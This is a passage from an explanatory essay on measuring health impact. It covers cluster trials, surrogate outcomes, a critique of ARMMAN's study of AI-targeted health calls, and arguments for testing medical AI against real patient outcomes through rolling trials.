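Adding patients at the same sites helps less and less. Each group needs at least 10,800 × ICC sites, however large the sites are, which is 11 sites for an ICC of 0.001 and 33 for 0.003. A country with 16 districts could not run the trial with an ICC of 0.003 by randomising districts.

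Randomising sites instead of individuals increases the required sample size much more when the outcome is care-seeking, which depends heavily on whether there is a good clinic nearby. In rural India, the intracluster correlation for having at least four antenatal visits was 0.15. With 200 women per site, a trial with that outcome would need about 30 times as many women as one that randomised individuals.

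### When a stand-in outcome misleads

Trials that large are expensive, so researchers often measure a surrogate, which is something that changes sooner or more often than health does. According to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024), 20% to 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition.

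Some stand-ins for patient outcomes are justified. Lowering high blood pressure does not make a person feel better, but trials have repeatedly shown that it prevents heart attacks and strokes. Ellenberg (1993) explains in *Surrogate endpoints* that new blood pressure drugs therefore only had to be shown to lower blood pressure.

The cancer drug bevacizumab shows how a stand-in for patient benefit can fail. Regulators approved it for breast cancer after a trial found that patients lived longer before their cancer grew. Later trials found a smaller delay in cancer growth, no improvement in survival and more side effects, and regulators withdrew the approval, as *An urgent call to raise the bar in oncology* recounts.

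A treatment can improve a stand-in measure without affecting the part of the disease that kills, or can cause harm that the stand-in does not measure. The stand-in may also be a sign of good health rather than a cause of it. For example, women who listen to health messages may be more careful about their health in general, and persuading other women to listen would not make them equally careful.

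*Scoping and targeted reviews to support development of SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions* says that a reliable stand-in should capture the whole effect of the intervention on the final outcome. *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* adds that a stand-in is valid only for a particular outcome, type of intervention and population. A stand-in also needs checking at two levels, according to *The Evolving Scenario in the Assessment of Radiological Response for Hepatocellular Carcinoma*. For health messages, this means checking that women who listen more are healthier, and that programmes with larger increases in listening also have larger improvements in health.

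A trial of Kilkari, an Indian government service similar to ARMMAN's, shows why the second check matters. *The impact of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication program* (LeFevre, Shah and colleagues, 2022) randomised 5,095 pregnant women in Madhya Pradesh to receive either up to 72 weekly calls or none. On average, 65% of the women in the Kilkari group heard at least half the content of the calls they answered. Yet the rate of exclusive breastfeeding, the trial's main outcome, was almost the same in both groups (10.8% with Kilkari and 10.4% without).

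Women who heard at least half of the relevant messages breastfed exclusively more often than everyone else (13.4% against 10.1%). This difference alone doesn't show that the messages worked, because women who kept the same phone number, and so kept receiving calls, also tended to be richer and better educated.

Kilkari did seem to change other behaviour. Use of reversible contraception was 3.7 percentage points higher in the Kilkari group, while breastfeeding immediately after birth was about 3 points lower. More listening can therefore be a reasonable stand-in for some behaviours but not others, even within the same service.

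### ARMMAN's survey of health behaviour

ARMMAN's earlier trials had shown that well-chosen service calls keep women listening to its automated messages. Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues tested whether the calls also change what women do. They enrolled 34,453 women in three cohorts between October and December 2023 and randomly split each cohort in two. All the women received the automated messages. In one half of each cohort, a decision-focused model also chose women to receive a single call from a health worker. The researchers ran the same model on the other half and recorded whom it would have chosen.

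Between June and October 2024, interviewers telephoned the women who had given birth since the earlier calls. The interviewers did not know which group each woman was in.

| Step | Called group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the model | 4,495 | 4,495 |
| Answered the service call | 3,469 | No call |
| Gave birth after the calls | 1,496 | 1,901 |
| Answered the survey | 701 | 850 |

The researchers then paired each surveyed woman in the called group with a control from the same cohort whose Whittle index, the model's priority score, was within 0.01 of hers. The idea is that the model would have been equally keen to call either woman. These are the three results that the researchers highlight, from the first two cohorts:

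| Answer | Control group | Called group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium after the birth | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Still taking iron after the birth | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Baby weighed 2.5 or more | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

Dasgupta and colleagues report these as improvements of 28% for calcium, 22% for iron and 9% for birth weight, although the percentages in the table imply 25% for calcium. They call all three statistically significant, but the iron result does not meet the usual p-value threshold of 0.05.

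They also interpret the third result as better knowledge of the baby's weight. But 99% of the women in both groups said they knew the weight, and the scoring counted an answer as correct if the weight was at least 2.5, presumably in kilograms. Taken literally, the result means that fewer babies were underweight in the group that received a telephone call. That would matter more than any change in knowledge, but it would be a surprisingly large effect for one call.

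### Testing the calcium result

The survey had 23 questions. If the calls had no effect and the answers were independent, there would be a 69% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05, and about a one in three chance of two or more. The study found two. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of questions, which gives 0.002. None of the results meets this stricter threshold.

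The third cohort, which included more than a third of the women, showed no significant difference. Dasgupta and colleagues explain that these women already listened more, so there was less to gain. This is plausible, but it would be more convincing if they had predicted it before seeing the answers.

The most serious problem is that the called group includes only women who answered the service call. The researchers excluded the nearly one quarter of chosen women who did not answer, but they could not exclude similar women from the control group, because nobody had called that group. Women who answer a health worker's call may well be more likely to take their tablets too. Matching on the Whittle index helps only as far as the index reflects this difference.

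The survey removes some of this bias, since women who never answer the phone would be missing from both groups. By a rough calculation from the numbers at each step, women who would have missed the service call still make up about 19% of the surveyed controls. If 15% of them took calcium, about 26.6% of the other controls did. Excluding the women who would have missed the call would then shrink the gap between the groups from 6 percentage points to 4 and raise the p-value to about 0.17. The bias would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap, but a moderate bias is enough to make the result inconclusive.

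To avoid this problem, Boehmer and colleagues recommend comparing everyone chosen in both groups, whether or not they answered. This would dilute the measured effect somewhat, but researchers can correct for that using the share who answered. ARMMAN could also make a neutral call to the controls, perhaps to confirm their address, and leave out those who did not pick up.

Women's answers on the phone are themselves a proxy for what they do. In the mMitra trial, over 67% of women said they had taken calcium during pregnancy, but none of their health cards recorded anyone giving or prescribing it. The cards were clearly incomplete, so this does not show that the women were wrong. But a friendly call from ARMMAN may make a woman more inclined to give the answer ARMMAN hopes for.

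An earlier study was also inconclusive. In *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions on Health*, Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues (2024) enrolled 60,464 women and asked 20 questions. Their main comparison used 218 pairs and included women from the called group only if their listening had risen relative to other women's. This selection should have favoured the calls, but the difference in the combined score could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

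The same study found that the calls increased listening by about 7 seconds per message, or 89 seconds over the next 12 messages. If behaviour changed after so little extra listening, the conversation with the health worker may explain part of the change. The evidence suggests that greater engagement may improve health behaviour, at least for calcium, though Verma and colleagues conclude more strongly that it translates directly into better behaviour.

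### Training and testing on treatment outcomes

Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue in *Position* that medical AI as a whole has this problem. Developers train and test models on textbooks, guidelines and doctors' opinions, which stand in for what happens to patients after treatment. Among the general-purpose medical models Kaul and Khurshid reviewed, the only ones trained on real treatment outcomes were small models that read sequences of coded health records rather than text. Of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, they found 16 that tested treatment decisions against such outcomes and that other researchers could reuse.

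Agreement with doctors can be weak evidence that a grader is accurate. In OpenAI's HealthBench test, GPT-4.1 grades other models' answers. It agreed with doctors on whether an answer was factually accurate about as well as doctors agreed with each other. But only two doctors had judged each answer, and they often disagreed. Kaul and Khurshid calculate that the same data could arise whether GPT-4.1 was right every time or only 66% of the time.

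In another example, an 87-year-old woman was taking one drug for her heart and a second for swollen feet, a side effect of the first. An AI tool that follows guidelines recommended more of the second drug. Her doctor had instead replaced the first drug and reduced the second, and she recovered. Guidelines rarely cover problems caused by earlier prescriptions, though one case cannot show that the tool's plan would have failed.

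Kaul and Khurshid want developers to train models on records that follow patients over time, and to test how well the models predict the results of randomised trials. They also want developers of models for tasks such as diagnosis to at least estimate how much their models improve outcomes. Kaul and Khurshid accept that most health databases are not ready for large-scale training, and expect the shift to take years.

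The case for using patient outcomes is stronger for testing models than for training them. A model trained on outcome records could repeat the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma. Randomised trials avoid that problem, but a language model may already have been trained on the published results, so the fairest tests would use trials that have not yet been published. Poor countries also have the fewest records to train on, and a treatment that works in a well-equipped hospital may help patients less in a clinic that cannot monitor its side effects.

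### Are trials too slow?

A model can become outdated before its trial ends, as happened with GPT-4o in Nairobi. Joshi and colleagues doubt that even adaptive trials, which change their design as results arrive, can keep up with AI. Trials are also expensive. *Scoping and targeted reviews to support development of SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions* cites median estimates of up to $21.4 million for a phase 3 trial, the large kind that usually comes before a drug's approval.

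A trial can be slow for reasons other than the number of patients it needs. Penda has 400,000 visits a year, so enrolling 21,600 patients there would take about 20 days, or perhaps two months after allowing for clustering. The Nairobi trial took longer to enrol fewer than half as many. If Penda's ordinary records captured treatment failures reliably, researchers would not have to telephone every patient, and a much larger trial could be faster and cheaper.

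This makes a rolling trial possible. The clinics would keep a small, randomly chosen share of visits or staff without the model, and the rest would always use the latest version. The results would show whether using an up-to-date model helps, even though no version stays in use for long. Joshi and colleagues also suggest micro-randomisation, which randomises what the tool does on each occasion, such as whether an alert appears at a particular visit. It suits tools whose effects appear quickly, but not one like AI Consult, which also taught officers to avoid mistakes at later visits.

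A rolling trial cannot detect the effect of every upgrade. If one version has a failure rate of 1.5% and the next has 1.4%, detecting the difference would take about 450,000 patients, more than Penda sees in a year. For changes that small, developers will have to rely on silent trials and on proxies such as treatment errors, and use the rolling trial to check whether fewer errors mean fewer failures.

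Routine records also need checking. In the mMitra trial, over 90% of women said they had made at least three antenatal visits, but only 20% of their cards recorded that many. The researchers could not measure anaemia, the trial's main outcome, because haemoglobin results were missing. The cards were also more complete in the group that received messages. A programme can therefore improve the records without improving anyone's health, and researchers who relied on them would count the difference as impact. Telephoning a few hundred randomly chosen patients from each group would show whether this was happening, and would cost much less than following up everyone.
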